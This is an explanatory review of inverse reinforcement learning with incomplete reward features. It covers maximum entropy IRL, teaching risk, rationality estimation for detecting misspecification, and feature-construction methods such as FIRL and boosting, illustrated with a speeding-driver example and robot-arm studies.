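# Constructing or learning missing reward features during inverse reinforcement learning

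## Rewards built from features, and three ways a feature can be missing

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from how they act. The learner, a computer program, observes a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm, then looks for a reward function under which the behaviour makes sense. A reward function is a rule that gives every situation a score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and the program searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. But people are bad at writing rewards down and find it easier to show the behaviour they want. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that they can drive well enough but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well.

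Most IRL methods keep the search for a reward function manageable by fixing a short list of reward features in advance. A reward feature is a measurable property of a situation, such as a car's speed or the distance from a robot's hand to a laptop. The learner then only has to find out how much each feature counts. If the list lacks something the person cares about, more demonstrations will not help, because the learner cannot represent that preference. Researchers have spent nearly two decades developing ways to add the missing features.

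### From demonstrations to weights

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of:

- a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions;
- the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
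- a reward function r.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following it. IRL replaces the reward r with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, or trajectories, from someone pursuing their own reward, called the true reward. In experiments, the experimenter knows the true reward but the learner does not.

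The standard assumption about its form is that it is linear:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the vector of feature values in state s, and w is the vector of weights. The feature span is the set of all rewards that some choice of w can produce.

Abbeel and Ng define a policy's feature expectations, μ(π), as the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then the value of the policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w·μ(π). A learner that reproduces the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore earns as much true reward as the demonstrator, even if it never discovers the weights. This guarantee holds in full only if the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features. If the true reward is instead w·φ(s) plus a leftover term ε(s), the learner can do worse than the demonstrator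 by an amount proportional to the largest value of ε. Abbeel and Ng describe this as a graceful degradation, which is a fair description when ε is small.

Matching feature expectations still leaves a choice open, since many policies match them, and many rewards (zero everywhere, for instance) make any behaviour at all optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity by taking, among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated features, the one that commits itself to nothing further. It has a simple form:

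P(τ | w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

The vector f(τ) adds up the features along trajectory τ, and Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore allows for demonstrators who make mistakes. The formula is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

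Learning then means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction in which to move the weights, is a difference of two feature counts:

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ_τ P(τ | w) f(τ)

The first term is the average count in the demonstrations, and the second is the expected count under the current model. If the demonstrator spends more time in the middle lane than the model predicts, the weight on the middle lane goes up. The two counts are equal at the best weights. The program can compute the second term with two passes through the states, without listing every trajectory. The backward pass computes the probability of each action under the current weights, and the forward pass computes the expected number of visits to each state.

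Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, describing each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. With only these features, the model's most likely route on held-out trips shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time.

The linear form has also lasted because it is convenient. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) returns to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that the reward should stay linear to keep the computation feasible, and that any nonlinearity should go into the features. Robotics papers such as *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) still combine a linear reward with the maximum entropy model. But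 putting the nonlinearity into the features only helps if the designer knows which nonlinearity to use.

### A preference that no weights can express

A driver likes speed and dislikes being caught. Going fast is worth 1 to her when no police are near and −2 when they are, and going slowly is always worth 0. The learner has two features, "fast" and "police near", each equal to 1 or 0.

| Situation | fast | police near | fast AND police near | True reward |
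|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, police near | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, empty road | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast, police near | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Without the fourth column, the learned reward has two weights, a (for "fast") and b (for "police near"). Speeding up on an empty road changes the reward from 0 to a. Speeding up near police changes it from b to a + b, which is also a difference of a. But the driver's own gain from speeding is +1 on an empty road and −2 near police, and a cannot equal both. Adjusting b doesn't help, because the police car is there whether she speeds or not.

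Now put the fourth column back. The reward

r = fast − 3·(fast AND police near)

gives 1 on the empty road, 1 − 3 = −2 near police, and 0 at low speed. It fits exactly, and it is still a weighted sum.

Without that column, the weight a learner gives to speed depends on how often police are near. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat each moment as a separate choice between fast and slow, and assume the driver chooses according to the maximum entropy model. She then speeds in 73% of the moments when the road is empty and 12% of those when police are near. If police are near half the time, she speeds in about 43% of all moments. The learner can only fit that overall rate, so it settles on a weight of about −0.30 for speed, and the best policy under that reward never speeds. If police are near only a tenth of the time, the overall rate is 67%, the fitted weight is about +0.71, and the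 best policy always speeds, even when police are near.

So the same driver, with the same preferences, appears timid or reckless depending on the traffic. In both cases the predicted counts of "fast" and "police near" match the demonstrated ones exactly, so the gradient is zero and the fitting procedure has nothing left to correct. A separate check on how well the best weights explain her individual choices might reveal the problem. On a real highway, speed also affects how soon a car meets or leaves the next patrol car, so b would affect the predicted driving, but it still would not represent what she objects to.

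### Missing combination, unlisted feature, unrecorded quantity

In the example, both features were on the list but their conjunction was not. This is a missing combination, meaning a needed feature that is a function of the supplied features but is not itself among them. The supplied features it is built from are component features (some papers say "atomic features"), and the new feature is a composite feature.

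Suppose next that the designer never put a police detector on the list, which holds only "fast" and, for example, the current lane. Speeding in a given lane then has the same feature values whether the road is empty or a patrol car is alongside, so every function of those values gives both situations the same reward. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that the chosen features limit which rewards can be learned, whether the function on top of them is a weighted sum or a neural network. But the raw state, the full recorded description of the situation, still contains the position and type of every vehicle, and a program could use these to compute the distance to the nearest patrol car. Here the police detector is an unlisted feature. In the paper's robot-arm experiments, the raw state is 36 numbers, of which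 27 are coordinates of the arm's joints and of nearby objects and 9 describe the orientation of the hand. The horizontal distance from hand to laptop is not one of the 36, but it can be computed from them.

Finally, the recording might also leave out vehicle types. A patrol car is then just a position and a speed, like any other car, and "police near" becomes an unrecorded quantity, something the driver cares about that the raw state does not contain. On the robot arm, whether the cup is full would be an example. A learner might still be right if something recorded happens to correlate with police cars, such as keeping to the right-hand lane, but only for as long as that correlation lasts.

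In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) work out the damage from features the learner cannot see. In their smallest example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal demonstrator goes to the right-hand end and shuttles between the last two cells. A policy that does the same at the left-hand end looks identical to the learner but is about the worst it could follow. A mediocre demonstration is safer. If the teacher shuttles between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the learner can confuse this only with shuttling between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour, which loses much less reward.

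Haug and colleagues measure this with the teaching risk. Let A be the matrix that converts the full feature values into what the learner sees, and scale the true weights w* to length 1. The teaching risk is the largest value of w*·v over all vectors v of length at most 1 for which Av = 0. This is the length of the part of w* that lies in directions the learner cannot see. Once the learner has matched the part of the demonstrator's feature expectations that it can see, its loss of true reward is at most the teaching risk multiplied by the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. In the five-cell row, the risk is 1, the maximum, because the one visible cell carries no reward.

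For the speeding driver, the full weights are 1, 0 and −3. If only the conjunction is missing, the teaching risk is 3/√10, or about 0.95. If "police near" is missing too, the risk stays the same, because that feature has zero weight of its own. The teaching risk therefore measures how much of the reward is missing, but it does not distinguish a missing combination from an unlisted feature or an unrecorded quantity, and the kind of remedy that could work depends on which of these it is.

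Methods that join supplied features with AND and NOT can construct missing combinations of those features, but no other missing features. The same limit applies to kernel and Gaussian-process methods, which make the reward a flexible nonlinear function of the supplied features. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly assume that a domain expert has already provided every indicator that might bear on the reward. A neural network that takes only the supplied features as input has the same limit as a kernel method, but one that takes the raw state can in principle also construct an unlisted feature. Methods that select from a library of ready-made functions, or derive features from the expert's policy, likewise depend on what those functions take as input.

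People can also supply the feature more directly. They can guide a robot through a feature trace, a sequence of states along which one feature steadily decreases, or they can judge which behaviours resemble each other. Both kinds of teaching can work on the raw state, so they can add features that were not listed in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* instead uses a language model to name the missing feature and write a function that computes it, though the function can only use quantities that the system records. If the feature depends on an unrecorded quantity, none of these methods can supply it unless somebody changes what the learner observes. Haug and colleagues give the example of fitting an autonomous vehicle with additional sensors.

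All of this concerns what a method can represent. Testing whether it finds the right feature from a few dozen demonstrations requires experiments and a way to measure success.

### Expected value difference and the transfer test

The usual yardstick is the expected value difference, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, compute it by finding the best policy under the learned reward, measuring how much true reward that policy collects, and subtracting the result from what the best policy under the true reward collects. Choi and Kim average the difference over all states:

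EVD = (1/|S|) Σₛ [v*(s) − v^π′(s)]

Here v* is the value of the best policy under the true reward, π′ is the best policy under the learned reward, and both policies' values use the true reward. Zero means the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would.

Comparing a learned reward directly with the true one can be misleading. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) point out that multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the best policy unchanged, so two rewards can look very different and still have the same best policy. Direct comparison also requires the true reward, so it can be used only in tests where the experimenter knows that reward. Other measures exist, but they have their own faults.

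A low score can also mislead, as the speeding driver shows. The learner whose demonstrations came from a road where police were nearby a tenth of the time concluded that speeding is always good. On that road it earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per moment, while the best policy earns 0.9, a loss of only 0.2. With the same learned reward on a road where police are nearby half the time, it earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while the best policy earns 0.5. The loss is now 1.0, five times as large.

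A learner without the right features can still do well in its training environment by relying on coincidences in that map. To detect this, experimenters use a transfer test, scoring the learned reward in new environments where the objects have been rearranged. Levine and colleagues used four new random environments for each training environment, and Choi and Kim used ten. A learner that relied on coincidences should do badly in the new environments, while one that found the right features should do well in both.

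### Objectworld and the police highway

Researchers have used two simulated environments from Levine and colleagues to compare methods. One of them, Objectworld, is a square grid, 32 cells by 32 in their main tests, with coloured objects scattered over it. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of sending it in a random direction instead. Every object has an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive in cells that are within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet the first condition but not the second, and zero everywhere else.

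The learner receives the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. In a second version, it instead receives yes-or-no features of the form "the nearest object of this colour is closer than d". Two colours on a 32-cell grid produce 128 of these features, most of which are irrelevant to the reward. The inner colours, and any outer colours after the second, are distractor features, included to test whether the learner can ignore them. The demonstrations are only 8 steps long.

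Choi and Kim simplified the objects to one colour each and set the three reward levels at 1, −2 and 0, which gives objectworld the same reward structure as the speeding driver example. If A means "near colour 1" and B means "near colour 2", the reward is −2·A + 3·(A AND B), where A corresponds to speeding and B to an empty road. As before, no weights on A and B alone can produce this reward.

The highway has three lanes of traffic moving at a constant speed. The agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. Every other vehicle is either a car or a motorcycle, and either police or civilian. The features give the agent's speed and lane and its distance to the nearest vehicle of each type, ahead and behind. The demonstrator drives as fast as possible but avoids going more than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of police. Levine and colleagues used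 32-step simulated demonstrations and also recorded people driving in the simulator.

Linear methods can fail badly on such a road. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) had already run tests on a similar highway with an "outlaw" driver, who speeds except near police. The demonstrator's average speed was 2.375, while Abbeel and Ng's linear method averaged 1.055 and a random baseline 1.053. This resembles the learner in the worked example, which never speeds, but the missing conjunction may not be the only cause. Levine and colleagues also report that the number of distractor features overwhelmed a related method, which could build new features but could not discard irrelevant ones.

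The choice of tests is also biased. Levine and colleagues say that they picked tasks to be hard for linear methods, and they expect the plain maximum entropy method to do about as well as theirs when good features are already on the list. In both objectworld and the highway environment, the component features are always on the list from the start, including the distance to the police on the highway. A good transfer score in either environment is therefore evidence that a method can find a missing combination of listed features. Testing whether it can find unlisted features requires starting the learner from something closer to the raw state.

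## Noticing that the features cannot explain the human

In the speeding example, the fitting procedure gave no sign that anything was wrong. A full probability distribution over the weights would not have helped, because it only compares weights with each other and leaves out the possibility that all of them are wrong. A learner therefore needs a separate way to notice that its list of features is incomplete before trying to extend it.

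### Estimating rationality instead of assuming it

One such check uses a parameter that most IRL methods hold fixed. With the parameter written in, the maximum entropy model is

P(τ | w, β) = exp(β w·f(τ)) / Z(w, β)

The rationality parameter β is zero or more and sets how consistently the person chooses trajectories with high reward. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large, she almost always picks the best trajectory. The formula in the previous section is the case β = 1.

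Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed that a robot estimate β from the person's behaviour. If the feature list contains what she cares about, some choice of weights makes her behaviour look nearly optimal and the estimate is high; otherwise, her behaviour looks haphazard under every choice of weights and the estimate is low. Only the product of β and w enters the formula, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. To make values of β comparable, the learner considers only weight vectors of length 1.

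Removing the feature "fast AND police near" from the list makes the speeding driver look about a tenth as rational, if police are near half the time. With both "fast" and the conjunction on the list, her weights are 1 and −3, a vector of length √10, so β is about 3.2. With "fast" alone, the best-fitting weight is −0.30, which means a weight of −1 and a β of 0.30.

### Corrections: how much effort did the push waste?

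Bobu and colleagues first applied the idea to physical corrections, in which a person pushes a robot arm while it carries out a task. The program spreads the push smoothly over the rest of the planned path, which gives a corrected trajectory with new feature values. A standard learner then shifts its weights in the direction of the change:

w′ = w + α ΔΦ

Here ΔΦ is the difference in feature values between the corrected and the planned trajectory, and α is a step size. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away from her body, and the feature list includes height above the table but not distance to people. Her push also lowers the arm a little, so the robot learns to stay closer to the table, which she never asked for.

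Inferring β and the weights together is too slow to do while the arm is moving. Bobu and colleagues get around this by assuming that the person first decides which feature values she wants and then looks for the easiest push that produces them. All pushes that lead to the same feature values earn the same reward, so the weights cancel and only effort remains. The program searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature change as the actual push u. The log-probability of the actual push is then approximately

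−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate, here in the form used by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

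For example, suppose a push has two components, down and sideways, and λ is 1. The only listed feature is height above the table, which only the downward component changes.

| Push | Down | Sideways | Effort spent | Least effort for the same height change | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the table | 5 | 1 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Away from the body | 1 | 5 | 26 | 1 | 0.04 |

Both pushes take the same effort. But someone who only wanted the cup slightly lower would hardly have pushed five units sideways, so the second estimate is 25 times smaller.

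To find out what values of β̂ to expect in practice, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed JACO arm once as it carried a cup. They told each participant to correct a particular feature: the distance to the table, the distance to the person or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during these trials. Afterwards the researchers computed β̂ with different lists of features, so that the same push was explainable with some lists but not others. The estimates were significantly higher for explainable pushes (p = 0.0017) and close to zero for most unexplainable ones. The unexplainable pushes still changed the listed features noticeably, so a standard learner would have learned something false from them.

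The program also uses these labelled pushes to calibrate the learner, computing the probability q that the listed features explain a new push based on the distribution of β̂ in each group and the size of the feature change. It then updates the weights to w′ = w + α q ΔΦ, which is the standard update when q is 1 and leaves the weights unchanged when q is 0.

Another 12 participants then corrected the arm while it was learning. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and each fault had one task with the relevant feature on the list and one without it. Regret was the distance between the feature values of the robot's trajectory and those of the desired one. When the feature was missing, the learner that estimated β ended with significantly lower regret than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two performed about equally well (p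 = 0.9991). Participants also reported that the learner that estimated β made fewer unwanted changes to parts of the task that had been right.

The method only avoids harm. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle, but it no longer drifts towards the table as well. The calibration data also came from the same kind of arm and the same kinds of correction as the test. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet automate this calibration and that, without it, the method depends heavily on hand-set constants.

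### Demonstrations: inferring β and the weights together

A full demonstration usually doesn't need an answer in real time, so the program can afford the joint calculation. It starts with a prior belief b(w, β) and updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(w, β) ∝ P(τ | w, β) b(w, β)

Bobu and colleagues used a grid of 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximated Z with 1,500 sample trajectories. If β is zero, every trajectory is equally likely whatever the weights, so a demonstration that fits only a β near zero leaves the belief about the weights almost unchanged. The robot can report a problem when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every weight vector on the grid.

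In a test of this, 12 people guided the JACO arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table past a laptop. The feature list contained efficiency of motion, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights with a high β. Distance to the participant's body was not on the list, and when participants tried to keep the cup away from themselves, the belief spread almost evenly over all the weight vectors, at the lowest values of β. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered β further.

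Two further tests went less well. In one, participants again kept the cup away from their body but started from a different position, and some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. It correctly estimated a low β for participants who took a shorter path past the laptop. Pooling all the participants' demonstrations reduced the false confidence but did not eliminate it.

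The other test used a listed feature that people find hard to demonstrate. The table feature added up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the best demonstration moves the cup straight down to the table and then keeps it just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration of this kind did not clearly identify the weights, but all 12 together identified the right ones.

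### What a low β leaves open

The table test shows the main ambiguity in a low β, which may mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that she understands the task differently from the designer. A driver who mildly dislikes speed and pays little attention would also speed in 43% of moments, and a learner with only "fast" on its list would give her the same β of 0.30 as the driver who watches for police. Bobu and colleagues add that their method cannot distinguish an incomplete feature list from a wrong model of how people choose, because people might deviate systematically from the maximum entropy model even when the list is complete.

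More demonstrations can help distinguish random slips from a missing feature. The slips should average out, as they did in the table test, while a missing feature keeps producing behaviour that no weights can explain. But the demonstrations have to be varied, because twelve paths that all avoid both the person and the laptop would never show which of the two mattered.

A high β does not prove that the feature list is complete either, as the laptop mistake shows. The problem is worse for more flexible reward models, because a model that can represent almost any reward can fit almost any single demonstration. The check is therefore most informative for a linear reward over a short list of features, and less informative for the neural networks that might replace it.

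β also does not identify the missing feature. Because it is a single number, the same low value could come from omitting distance to people, omitting cup angle or many other causes. In their later work on feature traces, Bobu and colleagues use a low β only to decide when to ask the person to teach a new feature.

### Teaching risk: how much the list hides

The teaching risk from the previous section is the length of the part of the true weights that the learner cannot see. It measures the deficiency in the learner's features directly, whereas β measures an effect of that deficiency.

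Haug and colleagues also prove that, under a smoothness assumption, a truly optimal demonstrator looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express if the teaching risk is above zero. This result explains why β should fall. In their example of a five-cell row, the learner sees only the middle cell. A demonstrator who starts on the left crosses that cell once on the way to the right-hand end and never comes back. She should have returned to the middle cell if it were good, or stayed on the left if it were bad.

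They also bound how irrational she can look. For the best reward the learner can express, her apparent shortfall is at most

D · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the teaching risk, D is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and ‖A‖ is the most by which the learner's view can stretch a feature vector. The last factor is 3 for the speeding driver, whose risk is about 0.95, and about 0.1 when the risk is 0.1. A hidden feature with little weight may therefore go unnoticed, but little reward depends on it. The dangerous case is a high risk combined with behaviour that still looks sensible, which the formula allows because it only sets an upper limit. That is what happened when participants protected their clothes and the robot inferred a concern for the laptop.

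In simulations on a 20-by-20 grid with 100 true features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random partial views of the features. The spread in performance shrank as the teaching risk fell. But many learners with a high teaching risk also did well, especially when the discount factor was close to 1, since a patient learner only has to find one good region, even if it is far away. The guaranteed limit on the loss is therefore much higher than the typical loss.

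Unlike β, the teaching risk can rank candidate features. Haug and colleagues had a teacher repeatedly add whichever available feature reduced the risk most. This worked consistently better than adding features at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner's whole training for each candidate, which took far longer. For a learner who sees only "fast", this teacher would add the conjunction, which brings the risk to zero, rather than "police near", which leaves it unchanged. But computing the risk requires the true weights, so a learner can't use the risk to discover that a feature is missing, though a teacher who knows her own reward can use it to decide what to explain.

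### Listed features that the demonstrations leave undetermined

A robot can also misjudge a feature that is on its list. Suppose that someone demonstrating how to carry coffee concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have had too much else to attend to. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu (May 2026), describes this with a separate rationality for each feature:

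P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(τ))

If βᵢ is zero, feature i drops out of the formula whatever its weight, so the demonstrations look exactly as they would if the weight were zero. A single overall β does not reveal this, because a weight of zero on the laptop explains the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, but asking the person might.

To find features the person neglected, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying looks for those that vary a lot between demonstrations. The threshold depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to different subsets of the features and record how much each feature varies when attended to and when ignored. Bayes' rule then gives the most probable set of neglected features. Irrelevant features also vary widely, so a language model removes those that a typical person would not consider necessary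 for the task. The robot names the remaining doubtful features and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. When it fits the weights, it relies on the original demonstrations for the features the person had attended to and on the new ones for the features it asked about.

In simulation, a Jaco arm received 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, followed by up to five targeted demonstrations. With one neglected feature, the method recovered more reward than asking about random features did, and nearly as much as a version that was told which feature had been neglected. With two, the advantage depended on which pair was neglected.

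In a user study, twelve participants guided a real Franka arm under three conditions. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot gave no comment, showed the motion it had learned, or named the feature it was uncertain about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible reward, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, while the other two conditions made it worse, by 0.018 without comment and by 0.016 after showing the motion. But when the researchers refitted the demonstrations from the naming condition without the special weighting, the reward fell by 0.017, and when they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The gain therefore seems to come much more from the robot knowing what the person was attending to than from better demonstrations.

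The request was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved as far from the laptop as they could, while others came closer to show a safe working distance. Because the robot always named the right feature, the study did not test how well detection works on real people's demonstrations.

### Asking for choices instead of demonstrations

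Asking for another demonstration makes the person repeat something they have already struggled with. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) has the robot show two trajectories and ask which one the person prefers. It uses the same diagnosis to build the robot's starting belief about the weights, called an informed prior. For features the demonstrations covered well, the prior keeps what the robot learned from them. For neglected features it is flat, so any weight is equally plausible, and for irrelevant features it concentrates near zero. The robot then picks the pair of trajectories for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty most. These trajectories tend to differ in the neglected features.

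Across 20 simulated cases, this method recovered 13.0% more reward than standard preference learning after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions, in a case where a robot carrying a utensil had not learned to keep its distance from a person or to avoid pointing the utensil at her.

Twelve participants then answered ten questions per task, with and without the informed prior and with and without a sentence naming the neglected feature. The prior and the sentence each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Merker and colleagues also compared these participants' workload with that of the people who gave targeted demonstrations in the earlier study. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for answering questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall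 workload was also lower for answering questions, but not significantly.

Explanations can reduce performance if they continue for too long. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined. The simulated person was judging only the named feature, so her answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others. The named feature's weight kept growing, and because the length of the weight vector is limited, the other weights shrank.

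A wrong diagnosis also does damage, because a robot that mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one discards what it had learned about that feature and has to ask questions to recover it. When the researchers tested the robot with people, they gave it the correct diagnosis, as in the earlier study, and this time they also simulated the initial demonstrations.

Both 2026 methods assume that the list includes every feature the person cares about. If one is missing, the listed features may vary only because she is paying attention to something else, and the robot could ask about the laptop when she cares about her clothes.

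## Combining supplied features into new ones

A missing combination is hard to find because there are so many candidates, even though the learner already has everything the new feature depends on. A composite feature can include each component as it is, include it negated or leave it out, which gives 3^M candidates for M components. For "fast" and "police near" there are nine, counting the empty one. For the 128 distance features of a 32-cell objectworld there are about 10⁶¹. No program can try them all, so the learner has to use the demonstrations to find the few worth building.

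### FIRL: free the reward, then redraw the features

FIRL (feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning) takes a large collection of yes-or-no component features and returns a reward and the conjunctions it uses. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) designed it to pick out the components that matter to the demonstrated behaviour. It alternates between an optimisation step and a fitting step.

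In the optimisation step, the program lets the reward take any value in any state, whether or not the current features can express it. It requires only that the demonstrated actions come out best, by at least a small margin ε. Many rewards meet this condition, and the program picks the one closest to the current feature span:

minimise ‖r − r̂‖²

Here r lists the reward of every state, and r̂ is the nearest reward that the current features can express. The condition on the demonstrated actions becomes a set of linear constraints on r and on the value V(s) of each state. If the demonstrator took action a in state s, then

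V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

and for every other action a′ in that state,

V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a′) V(s′) + ε

In states that the demonstrations never visit, the inequality applies to all actions, without the margin. Minimizing a squared error under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle well. If r̂ equals r, the current list can explain the demonstrations. Otherwise, the difference between r̂ and r at each state shows where the list fails, which the single number β from the previous section cannot show.

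The fitting step then builds new features from r by growing a regression tree. Each split divides the states by the component feature that most reduces the spread of rewards within the resulting groups. Each final group, or leaf, is a conjunction of the components on the path to it, and the leaves replace the old features. The new features therefore separate states that the old ones grouped together despite different rewards, and merge states that the old ones separated despite equal rewards.

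One round is enough to repair the speeding example. Suppose the driver covers four stretches of road, one of which has a patrol car, and can take each stretch slowly or fast. That makes eight states. As before, treat each stretch as a separate choice, but now suppose that she always picks the option she prefers. She drives fast on the three empty stretches and slowly past the patrol car. The current features distinguish only fast from slow. With a margin of 1, the quadratic program gives these rewards, up to a constant:

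| Situation | Number of states | Reward r | Nearest reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, empty road | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Slow, police near | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fast, empty road | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fast, police near | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The largest gaps, 0.75 each, are beside the patrol car. Splitting the eight states on "fast" lowers the total squared spread of r from 2 to 1.5, while splitting on "police near" leaves it at 2, so the tree splits on "fast" first. Splitting both branches on "police near" then reduces the spread to zero. One of the four leaves is "fast AND police near", the conjunction the learner needed. In the next round, the features can express a suitable reward exactly.

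The example works partly by luck. If two of the four stretches had patrol cars, the two components would reduce the spread only when used together. A tree-growing rule that requires an immediate gain from every split would then never make the first one.

The reward in the table is as high for driving slowly past police as for speeding on an empty road, although the driver is indifferent to driving slowly anywhere. As long as each stretch is a separate choice, this reward and her true one lead to the same behaviour, so her demonstrations cannot settle the weights even once the right feature is found. On a real highway, a car that maximised the learned reward might tail a patrol car. Longer demonstrations in which she could do that but doesn't would rule this reward out.

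### Boosting: a classifier becomes the next feature

An older approach gets its new features from the planner's mistakes. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, started from maximum margin planning, a linear method that works with costs (rewards with the sign reversed) and a planner that finds the cheapest path. The method looks for weights that make the demonstrated path cheaper than every alternative by a margin. During training, it enforces the margin by giving the alternatives a discount, typically 1 for every state off the demonstrated path. The quantity to reduce is

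cost(demonstrated path) − min [cost(path) − discount(path)]

where the minimum is over all possible paths. This is zero when the demonstrated path is the cheapest even against discounted competition.

MMPBoost, the boosted version, repeats a loop:

1. Fit the weights of the current features and compute the discounted cost of every state.
2. Run the planner to find the cheapest path. If the features are inadequate, it will differ from the demonstrated one.
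3. Label the states on the planned path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1.
4. Train a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to predict these labels from the original features.
5. Apply the classifier to every state on every map, and add its output to the list as a new feature.

The new feature is high where the cost should rise and low where it should fall. It is a function of the original features, so it also has a value in states that neither path visited.

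Suppose that the linear fit to the speeding driver produces a car that always speeds, on a road with one empty stretch and one patrolled stretch. Both paths include "fast, empty road", so its labels cancel. "Fast, police near" gets +1 and "slow, police near" gets −1. A small tree fitted to these labels gives a feature g that equals −1 at low speed, 0 when fast on an empty road and +1 when fast near police. In other words,

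g = −1 + fast + (fast AND police near)

so the missing conjunction is now inside the new feature. A cost of 2g − 3·fast makes speeding one unit cheaper than driving slowly on the empty road and one unit dearer near police, which is enough to reproduce her choices.

In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell later simplified this procedure into a family of algorithms called LEARCH. LEARCH changes the cost function directly instead of adding a feature and refitting all the weights. It fits a function that is positive along the planned path and negative along the demonstrated one, then adds a multiple of it to the logarithm of the cost. Adding 0.5 to the logarithm multiplies the cost by about 1.65, and subtracting 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.61, so costs always stay positive, as path planners such as A* require. However, the learned preference is a sum of many small corrections, which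 is harder to interpret than a short list of weighted features.

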